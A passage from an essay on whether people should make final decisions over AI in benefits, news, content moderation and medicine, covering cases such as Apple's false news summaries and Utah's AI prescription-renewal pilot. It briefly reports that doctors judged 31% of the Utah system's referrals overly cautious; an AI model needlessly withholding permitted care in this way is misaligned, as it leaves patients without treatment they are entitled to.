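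If the official could make exceptions, Clara had a chance that Irene did not. That chance was worth having even though she was refused, just as a losing lottery ticket is worth something before the draw. If the official could not make exceptions, the only difference between the two cases is that somebody knew about Clara and took responsibility for refusing her.

Susienka would see that as a real loss to Irene, but it is hard to believe that the loss is large. Clara can't tell from her letter whether the official thought about her for ten minutes or ten seconds, and if the office had swapped the two signatures, neither woman would have noticed. People can be wronged without noticing, for example by a friend who mocks them in private, but a wrong that makes no difference to Irene's life is a weak reason to make every applicant wait longer for a decision.

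The public may lose more than Irene does. An official who refuses a hundred people like Clara may start to doubt the savings limit and raise her doubts with her managers, as Sandra Palmen did at the Dutch tax authority. Susienka argues that applying laws to particular people keeps open the question of whether the laws are good. A machine could correctly refuse the same hundred people without anyone questioning the limit. The office could keep some of this benefit by having staff read a sample of cases and talk to the applicants.

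### Huq's alternative and the replies to it

Huq concludes that none of four possible grounds justifies a general right to a human decision: accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the nature of the decision, or its wider effects on society. Because people already design and train every system, he interprets the right as a demand for human judgement after the machine has assessed someone.

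Huq's test case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when, in the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's words, "one conscientious human being" looked into it. Human review helped Taylor, but Huq worries about its effect on everyone else. Wealthier or better-informed people may be more likely to appeal, and reviewers can't always tell which appeals deserve to succeed.

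*What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, published in Psyche, gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents contesting low grades that their children deserved. Suppose an exam system gives 50 of 1,000 pupils grades that are too low. If ten of them appeal and win, but 20 pupils whose low grades were correct also win, the number of wrong grades rises from 50 to 60. The other 40 pupils with unfairly low grades gain nothing.

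Huq also doubts that human decisions are more dignified. A claimant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine her failings, rank her in minutes and perhaps take a dislike to her.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. It must also respect privacy, equality and due process, the legal guarantee of fair procedure. Taylor's case would then be a reason to repair the background check for everyone. Huq would still keep machines out of ethical decisions, and out of any decision where there is nothing suitable to predict.

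One reply is that even a well-calibrated system makes mistakes, and Taylor needs housing before the next version comes out. Huq answers that an error is not in itself a wrong and cites criminal courts, which accept that they will convict some innocent people but also let them appeal.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) reply that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They add that automation can change the decision itself by favouring whatever is easy to count. For example, a school that judges applicants by their grades alone no longer considers what they overcame to earn them. But they also accept that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output, so their argument supports having people decide from the start more than it supports having them review what an algorithm produces.

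Tasioulas objects to judging decisions by their results alone. He argues that explanation, reciprocity and having someone who answers for a decision also matter, but he doesn't think they rule out AI judges in every case. An agency could respect these values and still adopt most of Huq's proposal by testing its background check every month and letting Taylor speak to someone who can correct her record.

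### When people find human decisions fairer

Research generally finds that people are more comfortable with AI when a person is involved. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* summarises the reasons. People think humans are better at considering individual circumstances and showing empathy, and some expect a human to be easier to persuade. They also assume a person can explain the decision and answer for it. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) recognised that AI could be fast and objective, but saw it as a possible threat to dignity and autonomy.

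These beliefs may be wrong in a particular case. In-Mind describes patients who trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, although the doctor can neither explain nor change it. People can therefore tell a survey that they feel more fairly treated when their treatment is no fairer. Acting on the preference can also lead to worse results. Huq reports that Flint, Michigan, gave up an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes in 2018 because of community pressure, and that the people who took over found far fewer defective pipes.

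People can become more favourable to machines when they expect humans to be prejudiced. The psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues reported in 2021 that Americans and Singaporeans were more willing to let an algorithm decide who should get medical treatment first after the researchers emphasised inequality in medical outcomes. Embarrassment may have a similar effect. Huq cites users of the therapy chatbot Woebot who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

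Delay may matter as well. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese suggests in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, that many people would prefer an automated decision to one from an official who is perfunctory or takes years. He points out that eBay customers who use its automated dispute system are more likely to use the site again than those who never have a dispute. Those customers may already have been more frequent users, and a dispute over a purchase is a poor guide to how people feel about losing a benefit.

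Attitudes may also change as people get used to AI. Even a stable preference would not be enough to establish a right. *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, notes that not every preference deserves to become one.

### A mandate or an option

A government could require a person to make every decision of a certain kind, or it could let people ask for a human decision-maker. The White House took the second approach in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which proposed that people be able to opt out of automated systems where appropriate.

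The table assumes that an office refuses 10,000 claims a year, that a person needs half an hour to decide each one, and that one claimant in ten would ask for a person.

| | Mandate: a person always decides | Option: a person decides on request |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Everyone waits for an official | Only those who ask wait |
| Cost | 5,000 hours a year | 500 hours a year |
| Unequal take-up | None, though officials may still treat people unequally | Confident and well-informed people are likelier to ask |
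| The person's choice | Nobody can choose the machine | People can choose, if they know about the option |

The timing of the request matters as much as the right to make it. If Irene can ask for a person to decide only after an automated refusal, she has to manage without the grant while she waits. If she can ask beforehand, nothing takes effect until an official has decided, and she gets the same protection as under a mandate.

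Some arguments for a human decision support offering people the option of one, while others support requiring it. If the aim is to respect Irene, it seems odd to force an official on her when she would rather not discuss her debts with a stranger. An option also suits the argument from mercy, since people usually have to ask for mercy. The argument from exceptions better supports a requirement, because someone who doesn't understand the rule may not realise that she is an exception. So does Susienka's concern that officials and citizens will stop taking responsibility for their society, because Irene can't waive a benefit that belongs to everyone.

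An office could combine the two by having a person decide every refusal unless the claimant chooses the machine. A person would still decide the cases of claimants who never fill in a request form, and those who expect prejudice from an official could choose the machine. This would cost almost as much as a mandate if few people chose the machine. It would also offer little real choice if the machine took a day and an official took six weeks, because a claimant with no money for food could not wait.

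## Editorial decisions and content moderation

In the media, the case for human decisions depends less on individual choice than on editorial responsibility, the duty of a named person or publisher to answer for what they publish. This is because a benefits office can ask a claimant whether she wants a person to decide her case, but a newspaper can't ask everyone who might read a false story, and a video platform can't ask everyone who might come across a film of a murder.

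Editors can make the final decision when they can read something before it is published. Some AI-written news reaches readers with no editor involved, and it has contained serious errors. Editors who did not check have missed similar errors. Large platforms make too many moderation decisions for people to approve each one, and reviewing the worst posts may make people ill.

### Publishing, ranking and removing

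Newspapers and platforms have to decide what to publish, how to order it, and what to take down. At a local newspaper, people can do all of this. If the paper publishes 60 articles a day and an editor needs 20 minutes to check each, the checking takes 20 hours, which three editors can cover in seven-hour shifts. One of them can also arrange the front page, and removals are rare enough that the editors can discuss each one with a lawyer.

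A social media feed orders posts differently for each person who opens it. If 100 million people open an app ten times a day, the platform produces a billion rankings daily. Approving each one in five seconds, which is too little time to read the posts, would take about 200,000 people working seven hours a day. People can still choose what the software favours, such as posts that get many comments or posts from established news sources, and take responsibility for that choice.

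Platforms also remove too much content for people to approve each removal carefully. The EU requires large platforms to report each moderation decision to a public database. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci counted 353 million reports from the eight largest social media platforms in the database's first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day. Approving that many decisions at one minute each would take more than 8,000 people on duty every day. At ten minutes each, which is more realistic if the reviewer has to understand a joke or a local dispute, it would take 84,000.

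Delays in removing content would also do harm. After a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours, and its software blocked 1.2 million of those before anyone could see them. If every removal had needed a person's approval, copies would have stayed online while they waited for review, even though the judgement was the same each time. It makes more sense for a person to judge the video once and for software to find the copies.

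### Apple's news summaries

In late 2024, iPhones began to condense several news alerts into a short AI-written summary. One summary, under the BBC's logo, falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story* describes two more false summaries of BBC alerts. One declared the darts player Luke Littler world champion before he had played the final, and the other said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

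The BBC's editors had approved the original alerts but had no chance to approve the summaries. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, understood that a small model on each phone wrote the summaries after the alerts arrived. He concluded that language models should not write headline summaries without human review. But an editor could not have reviewed summaries that millions of phones were producing separately, so Apple's practical choices were to improve the model, warn users or switch the feature off.

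Apple switched off its AI news summaries on 16 January 2025, as AFP's *Apple sidelines AI news summaries due to errors* (2025) reports. That same week, the feature had turned a Washington Post alert into the false claim that Pete Hegseth had been fired, according to SAN's *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*. Apple later restored the summaries with a warning that they might change a headline's meaning. The handful of known errors doesn't show how often the summaries were wrong. But a false alert can mislead people who never open the article, and the publisher can't correct it.

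### AI assistants' answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, provides the best estimate of how often unedited AI gets the news wrong. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four AI assistants 30 questions about the news, and told them to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The broadcasters' journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and opinions added by the assistant.

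Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 81% had at least a minor one. About 20% had significant problems with accuracy.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Sourcing problems included claims that the cited source did not support and answers with no source. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio segment as evidence. It linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information. Sourcing aside, the assistants did best on simple facts. Journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup and 48% of answers about whether Donald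 Trump was starting a trade war.

The raters were not neutral, because their employers compete with AI assistants for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their work. The study also did not compare the assistants with humans. In 2005 the journalism researcher Scott Maier reported that news sources found errors in 61% of local news and feature stories in American newspapers. His method was too different for a direct comparison, but his result shows that editors also miss many errors. A reader who finds a mistake in a newspaper can at least ask a named editor to correct it.

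These figures are also old by AI standards. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. In July 2026, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) still cited the 2025 results, although AI companies had released much stronger models by then. The error rate may have fallen a good deal, but the audience has grown, with 10% of people using chatbots for news in a survey cited by Advanced Television, up from 7% a year earlier. The figure may be higher in Britain, since *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports on a survey by the media regulator, Ofcom.

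News organisations can lose trust over AI answers that they neither wrote nor approved. In BBC research that the EBU study cites, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone also applies, because a broadcaster can take part of the blame for a system it doesn't control.

### Errors that an editor could have caught

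In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which do not exist. The list credited the invented novels to real authors, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. The Philadelphia Inquirer also printed the list, which a freelance writer had produced for King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to newspapers. The writer told 404 Media that he had used AI and had not checked the result.

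People wrote the list, sold it and chose to print it, so humans formally made the final decision. Anyone could have found the error in perhaps half an hour by searching for the titles. Automation bias may explain the writer's mistake, but the newspaper's mistake was to print the list without checking it. Its owner had assumed that the supplier had an editorial process, and its own newsroom did not review the supplement.

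A good editorial policy may not be enough either. In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer, because it contained quotations that an AI tool had made up. The site's rules already banned unlabelled AI-generated material. The reporter explained that he had been ill and had used AI tools to extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog. Shambaugh himself noticed the false quotations.

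An editor who read only the draft would have had little reason to suspect the quotations, since they sounded like things Shambaugh might have written. She would have had to compare them with his blog. Few newsrooms do this for every quotation, because reporters rarely invent them. But if reporters use tools that sometimes generate false quotations, editors need the original sources as well as the article, just as a caseworker needs the bank record as well as the software's recommendation.

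### The Paris Charter and the EU's labelling rule

The Paris Charter, a 2023 code of ten principles, holds publishers responsible for what they publish. It asks them to assign responsibility for AI systems to particular people and to use only systems that have passed an independent evaluation. It also asks that recommendation systems respect the diversity and integrity of information, but it doesn't require human approval of every ranking. The charter is voluntary, so a newspaper that ignores it risks only its reputation.

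Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. They are exempt if the text has gone through "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. According to the law firm VdA, the disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

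The exemption gives publishers a reason to have an editor read AI-written articles, because many would prefer not to print a label. It also fits the possibility that readers care more about whether somebody takes responsibility for an article than about which tool drafted it. But the exemption does not define how thorough the review must be. An editor who skimmed an article for 20 seconds might satisfy it, and a careful editor who didn't compare the quotations with their sources almost certainly would. In both cases readers would see no label, and the quotations could still be false.

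The exemption also applies only to text. A publisher that uses a realistic AI-generated video of a politician must disclose that it is AI-generated, even if an editor has approved it. That seems sensible, because viewers tend to treat video as a record of what happened, and an editor's approval does not make an AI-generated video such a record.

Labels stating that AI made something are already fairly common. In a survey in nine countries, an average of 24% of people had seen one in the past week (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*). But readers can't tell from a label which sentences to doubt.

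### The Politico arbitration

Journalists at the American news organisation Politico have a union contract, ratified in 2024, that requires the company to give 60 days' notice and negotiate before it introduces AI tools that would materially affect their duties or could lead to layoffs. It also requires any AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

The union challenged two Politico products. "Live Summaries" posted AI-written text on the homepage during the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. Capitol AI Report-Builder generated 500-word policy reports for subscribers and cited journalists' work. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports that no editor checked either product's text and that both products made factual errors. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico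 had broken the contract, and wrote that AI "as used in these instances, cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

Politico's chief executive and editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision but "must adapt quickly" to competition from technology companies, according to Ponsford's *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (2025). In 2026 the company agreed to close the report builder and not to revive the summaries (NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*).

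The ruling shows that a promise of human oversight can have consequences when someone has the power to enforce it. Enforcement was slow, with the ruling coming 15 months after the union first complained in August 2024. The ruling concerns one contract and two products, and the published account comes from the side that won. It doesn't establish that AI can't write accurate summaries.

The NewsGuild, the journalists' union, wants more than oversight and demands that journalists have "the final say in published work". A newspaper that publishes 60 articles a day could do this, but if a service writes a new report whenever a subscriber asks for one, subscribers would have to wait for an editor, which would remove much of the reason for offering the service.

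### New York's bill on AI in the news

The first version of a New York State Senate bill would have required a human worker to review any news content that AI had created "in whole or in material part". The worker would have needed the authority to approve, reject or change the content before publication. Lawmakers later dropped this requirement, along with protections for journalists' jobs and sources.

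The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), in the version both chambers passed in June 2026, requires only a conspicuous label on news content that generative AI has "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". The attorney general could ask a court to stop violations and impose penalties of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The bill passed the Senate 53 to 7 and the Assembly 130 to 1, according to the Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026).

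In October, the bill was still awaiting action from Governor Kathy Hochul, who has until 31 December to sign or veto it. In November, she vetoed a different bill that would have required AI platforms to warn users that answers may be inaccurate. She considered it too broad and feared it might violate free-speech protections, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026). Two lawmakers had introduced the vetoed bill after Meta's AI generated false claims that they and several colleagues had been accused of sexual harassment.

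Like the EU's rule, the New York bill waives the label when people have been sufficiently involved, but the test is authorship instead of review. Content needs no label if it is eligible for copyright, which in the United States requires a human author. This test is a poor guide to whether an article is accurate. If an editor checked every fact in an AI-written article and found nothing to change, the EU would not require a label, but New York probably would. If a reporter thoroughly rewrote the same article without checking any facts, it would probably need no label in New York.

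### The press-freedom objection

Many people who want human editors in charge still oppose a law requiring them. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objects that the New York bill would make news organisations carry the government's preferred message. Ethics and Journalism's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* reports that he also fears officials would use their new power to influence coverage. An attorney general could investigate a newspaper that had criticised her and ask a court to stop it from publishing unlabelled articles.

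This concern has a strong legal basis. Calvert (2026), in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, cites *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, a 1974 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from politicians they had criticised. The court held that editors have the right to choose what to print. Calvert also considers the word "substantially" too vague for an editor to know whether AI translation or an AI summary of a meeting needs a label.

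AI labeling rules might hurt small newsrooms most. R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) argues that a large broadcaster can pay lawyers to assess each article, while a local newsletter might label everything or give up AI tools that help it cover council meetings. Labels on every article would not help readers tell which ones relied on AI.

Supporters reply that voluntary rules are too weak. Jon Schleuss, the NewsGuild's president, told Ethics and Journalism that newsrooms can change their AI guidelines whenever they like and that nobody can enforce them. TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content* notes that the Writers Guild of America also backed the bill. A labelling law doesn't forbid any story, and journalists' codes of ethics already call for transparency. Rottman prefers union contracts like Politico's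 because they restrain publishers without involving the state. But these contracts protect readers only where a union is strong enough to win them.

The objection is even stronger against the original bill. To prove that a person had reviewed an article properly, the state would have to examine drafts, editing records and perhaps messages between reporters and editors, which could reveal confidential sources. If the state accepted a ticked box as proof instead, the law would achieve little.

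Libel law avoids most of this problem, because a court asks whether a published statement was false and whether the publisher was at fault, regardless of how it was written. This gives publishers a reason to check AI-written accusations before publishing them. Libel law doesn't help readers who waste time looking for a novel that doesn't exist, but that harm is too small to justify letting officials inspect newsrooms.

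### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act allows software to remove a post without human approval. Users then have at least six months to complain, free of charge. Under Article 20, qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make those decisions solely by automated means. Small companies are generally exempt.

The European Commission has reported that users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through these systems in roughly the first two years, and that platforms reversed about 50 million of them, or 30%. Spending one minute on each complaint would take 2.75 million hours, a year's work for about 1,600 people. Together, the largest platforms can afford to employ several times that many people, so human review of complaints is much more practical than human approval of every removal.

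The reversals show that platforms make many mistakes, but not what share of their removals are wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, users challenge 100 of those removals, and the platform restores 30 posts. If those reversals were right, at least 3% of the removals were wrong. If all 900 unchallenged removals were also wrong, the figure would be 93%. To estimate the true rate, the platform would have to review a random sample of all removals, including unchallenged ones.

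The 30% also doesn't measure what people add, because a better model might have reversed the same decisions. The law doesn't clearly require a person to read each complaint, either. An explanatory passage in the act refers to human review where platforms use automated means, but the binding text requires only supervision by qualified staff and a decision that is not solely automated. A platform could have software propose an answer and give an employee a few seconds to confirm it, as Cigna did with its doctors.

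Users who remain dissatisfied can take the dispute to an independent body. According to the Commission, these bodies overturned about half of the decisions on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok posts in the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. This suggests that a platform's own review is often not thorough enough. It doesn't mean that half of all removals were wrong, because the bodies considered only about 1,800 disputes, probably among the more doubtful ones.

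Language affects both stages. Schjøtt Hansen and Blanke (2022), in *Ethical, societal, economic, environmental concerns & risks*, warn that moderation tools work less well in languages with little training data, which could keep minorities out of public debate. Speakers of those languages may therefore have more reason to complain, and a reviewer who relies on machine translation could repeat the tool's mistake.

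### Moderators' mental health

If a person must judge violent or abusive posts, that person has to look at them. Moderators may spend whole shifts watching killings, suicides and the abuse of children. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. The settlement covered more than 10,000 people but did not establish how many the work had made ill.

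In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators, most of them with severe symptoms, according to court documents that The Guardian reported in December 2024. All were suing Facebook's owner, Meta, and the company that had employed them. People who join such a lawsuit are more likely to be ill than those who don't, so the diagnoses don't show how common the disorder is among moderators. Some of the former moderators had also fled wars, which could have caused or worsened their symptoms.

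Surveys outside the courts also link moderation to psychological distress. Spence and colleagues questioned about 200 moderators and found that those who saw distressing material more often had more psychological distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma, which is trauma from exposure to other people's suffering. Moderators with supportive colleagues tended to do better. Because the survey took place at one point in time, it cannot show that exposure caused the distress, and distressed moderators may remember more of what they saw. Randomly assigning people to view such material would be unethical. Even so, the link with exposure, the clinical diagnoses and what psychologists know about trauma in police officers make it likely that the work harms some moderators.

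Requiring people to approve every removal would expose far more moderators to disturbing material. In the Christchurch case, moderators would have had to confirm the same killings more than a million times. The EU's rule against solely automated decisions on complaints is probably much less harmful, because a person who posts a film of a murder has less to gain from complaining than a shopkeeper whose advertisement the software mistook for a scam. Platforms could reduce exposure further by letting software answer complaints about exact copies of illegal images, but the rule prohibits this.

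Platforms can make moderation less distressing. In an experiment at Google by Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, moderators reported better moods when they saw images in black and white rather than in colour. Shorter shifts and the freedom to switch to milder material might also help. Speed targets undermine these measures because moderators fall behind if they look away for a minute after a distressing video, such as one of a child dying.

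Automated moderation still exposes some people to disturbing material, because developers need people to label examples before software can recognise abuse. In 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. Several told the magazine that the work had traumatised them. But a filter can use each label many times, whereas a moderator who must approve every removal has to look at each new copy.

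## Whether unknown harm justifies a rule of human decision

Precautions against AI can also do harm, which complicates the argument that people should make final decisions because AI's health effects are not yet known. If a person had to approve every removal of a violent video, for example, platforms would remove fewer videos by mistake, but more moderators would probably become ill.

Not knowing how AI affects health and well-being is a good reason to test AI systems and restrict some of them, but a weak reason to require human decisions, because the least understood harms mostly occur where no official, doctor or editor makes a decision.

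### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the view that possible serious harm can justify protective measures before anyone has proved the harm. *The Precautionary Principle* (2006), a blog post, quotes a weak and a strong version from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In the weak version, a lack of decisive evidence is not a reason to refuse to regulate. A government could restrict companion chatbots for children before it knew how many children they harmed. In the strong version, governments should prevent an activity that might seriously damage health until evidence shows that it won't.

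Few people reject the weak version of the precautionary principle, but it doesn't tell a government which measure to choose. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejects the strong version because every option carries risks, including doing nothing, so the principle "leads in no direction at all". For example, nobody has proved that software can decide benefits claims without harming anyone's health, but nobody has proved this about officials either. Officials make mistakes, some are prejudiced, and people go without money while they wait for a decision. If a benefits office could use only a method proven harmless, it could not decide any claims.

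Sachs replies in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that the strong version shifts the burden of proof to companies, which must research the dangers of their products before anyone is hurt, but doesn't require them to remove all risk. On this reading, a company selling benefits software would have to measure the software's errors before an office could rely on it, and officials would decide claims in the meantime. This supports a temporary rule of human decision, which the company could end by producing good enough evidence.

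### The harms a human decision could prevent

Even a justified precaution has to reduce the harm in question. The table applies this test to the main harms linked to AI.

| Harm | Would a human final decision prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | No. The user already decides whether to keep talking. |
| Delusions | No. They grow during the conversation, before anyone makes an official decision. |
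| Lost skill | Only if people decide before they see the software's answer. Approving its answers gives them little practice. |
| Strain at work | Only the fear of automatic suspension or dismissal. Software could still monitor workers and set their pace. |
| Wrongful refusal of benefits or care | Sometimes. Reviewers must correct more errors than they introduce, or at least more serious ones. |
| False news | Yes, if an editor checks each article against its sources. No editor could check every answer a chatbot gives about the news. |

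The rule helps most with wrongful refusals and false articles, where researchers understand the causes of harm fairly well. It helps least with dependence and delusions, which they understand least, so more uncertainty about chatbots does little to strengthen the case for the rule.

The woman who talks to a chatbot every night already makes the final decisions, including whether to believe what it tells her about her shoulder, whether to see a doctor and when to close the app. She has the authority and time to disagree with it, though she may lack the medical knowledge. Making the final decision may not protect her, since chatbot users in the trial by Bean and colleagues chose the right level of care no more often than the control group.

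Having someone else approve the chatbot's replies before she saw them would be impractical. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users received ten replies a week, and a reviewer spent ten seconds on each, OpenAI would need almost a million full-time reviewers. She would also lose her privacy and have to wait for answers at night.

A government could protect users better by regulating the product. For example, it could require developers to test whether their models become less safe in long conversations, or to warn users that daily personal conversations with AI made people lonelier in a French trial.

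Supporters of human decisions could reply that being judged by a machine might damage people's health in ways nobody has measured. This is possible, and it supports the rule better than any argument about chatbots does. But the health effects of being judged by an overworked official are also largely unmeasured.

### An example with 100,000 claims

Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 claims, all from people entitled to the money. The numbers are invented. Officials would wrongly refuse 5,000 claims. A machine would wrongly refuse either 4,000 or 6,000, and nobody knows which. The machine would decide at once, while officials would take six weeks. A successful appeal would take ten weeks.

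The table shows the total number of weeks that claimants would go without money.

| Situation | Officials | Machine with 4,000 errors | Machine with 6,000 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments during the queue; everyone wrongly refused wins an appeal | 650,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Payments during the queue; everyone wrongly refused wins an appeal | 50,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Payments during the queue; nobody appeals, and each error costs a year's benefit | 260,000 | 208,000 | 312,000 |

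If claimants get nothing while they wait, the machine is far better even if it makes more errors. Officials would prevent one wrongful refusal per 100 claims, but all 100 claimants would have to wait, so the wait is worthwhile only if an error does more than 100 times as much harm as one person's wait. An error that an appeal can reverse in ten weeks justifies a wait of less than a day, and an error that costs a claimant a year's benefit justifies three or four days. A six-week wait would make sense only if each error were as bad as 600 weeks without money. Losing a home might be that bad, but a six-week wait could also cause someone to lose their home.

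If the office pays people while they wait, the delay does little harm and the error rates matter most. If errors are permanent, the wrong choice does more harm, but that doesn't automatically favour officials. Officials make 5,000 errors, so using the machine causes permanent harm to 1,000 more people if it makes 6,000, and refusing to use it harms as many if it makes 4,000. When both rates are equally likely, the machine's expected number of errors is also 5,000.

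The case for officials is stronger if the machine might fail on a huge scale, as Robodebt did. Sunstein, in *Paralyzing Principle*, accepts that it can make sense to pay for protection against a small chance of disaster. A 1% chance that the machine will wrongly refuse 50,000 people would add about 450 errors to the expected total, which could justify keeping officials if the queue did no harm. But a supervisor watching the daily totals would probably notice such a failure and stop the machine, at much lower cost.

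If the machine paid the claims it approved and sent only its refusals to officials, the officials would have at most 6,000 files to read instead of 100,000, and might clear them in days.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The company Doctronic runs the system, and the state has waived some of its own rules to allow this. People make the final decisions at the start of the pilot, but their role in those decisions is meant to be phased out as evidence of safety accumulates.

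A patient proves her identity, photographs the label on her medicine, and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and changes in her health. The system also checks pharmacy records for a newer prescription. It can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change the treatment. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the price as $4.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs, ranging from vitamins and ibuprofen to statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and drugs that prevent blood clots. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioids.

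Under the agreement, doctors must approve each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors check every renewal afterwards. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state has since made the first stage stricter. Deseret News (2026) reports that the system must complete 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes before it can move to the next stage.

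Even a review of 250 renewals could miss rare dangers. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. If they found none among 1,250, they could rule out rates above about 0.24%, but 1,000 of those patients could have received their drugs before a doctor checked.

### Results so far

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. The doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the others. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

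Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one doctor found the prescription renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This standard is lenient, because a second doctor looked at the case when the first wanted more information, and approval from either was enough. The doctors worked with Doctronic and relied on information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a problem the AI had not asked about. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone don't show that the system is safe to use independently.

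By the end of September the system had received 2,317 renewal requests and completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, two doctors disagreed with the AI over safety. If all 13 were completed, they would make up more than 2% of completed renewals. The company says there have been no adverse events, but a patient whose kidneys were slowly getting worse might not know there was anything to report.

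The state has little evidence of benefits either. About three months after the launch, its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said the state planned to measure most benefits in later stages. The page mentioned anecdotal advantages, such as service at any hour and in several languages.

### The harm of delay and the value of a visit

The state's main argument for the pilot is that people are also harmed when they run out of medicine. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate associating about 125,000 US deaths a year with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. This is a poor guide to how many lives the pilot could save, because people also stop taking medicines because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness. But about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment.

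For some patients, however, the delay has a purpose. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board, says he often finds that a patient's medical history or situation has changed after six months.

The AI may also lack the information to notice such changes, because pharmacy records don't contain blood test results or doctors' notes. The office claims the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that Nonalgorithmic says requires blood tests for safe use. In May the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or have a free video appointment, but let them decline both. It reasoned that a strict requirement would exclude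 people without a regular doctor, and that doctors and pharmacists often renew prescriptions with little information too. It acknowledged that missing information matters most in long-term illnesses, which the pilot is meant to treat.

### Critics of the pilot and the question of liability

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. It objected that the state had not consulted it before the launch, and that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical judgement. The state refused the next day, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was safe because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer about the first stage, but the pilot is meant to end this review.

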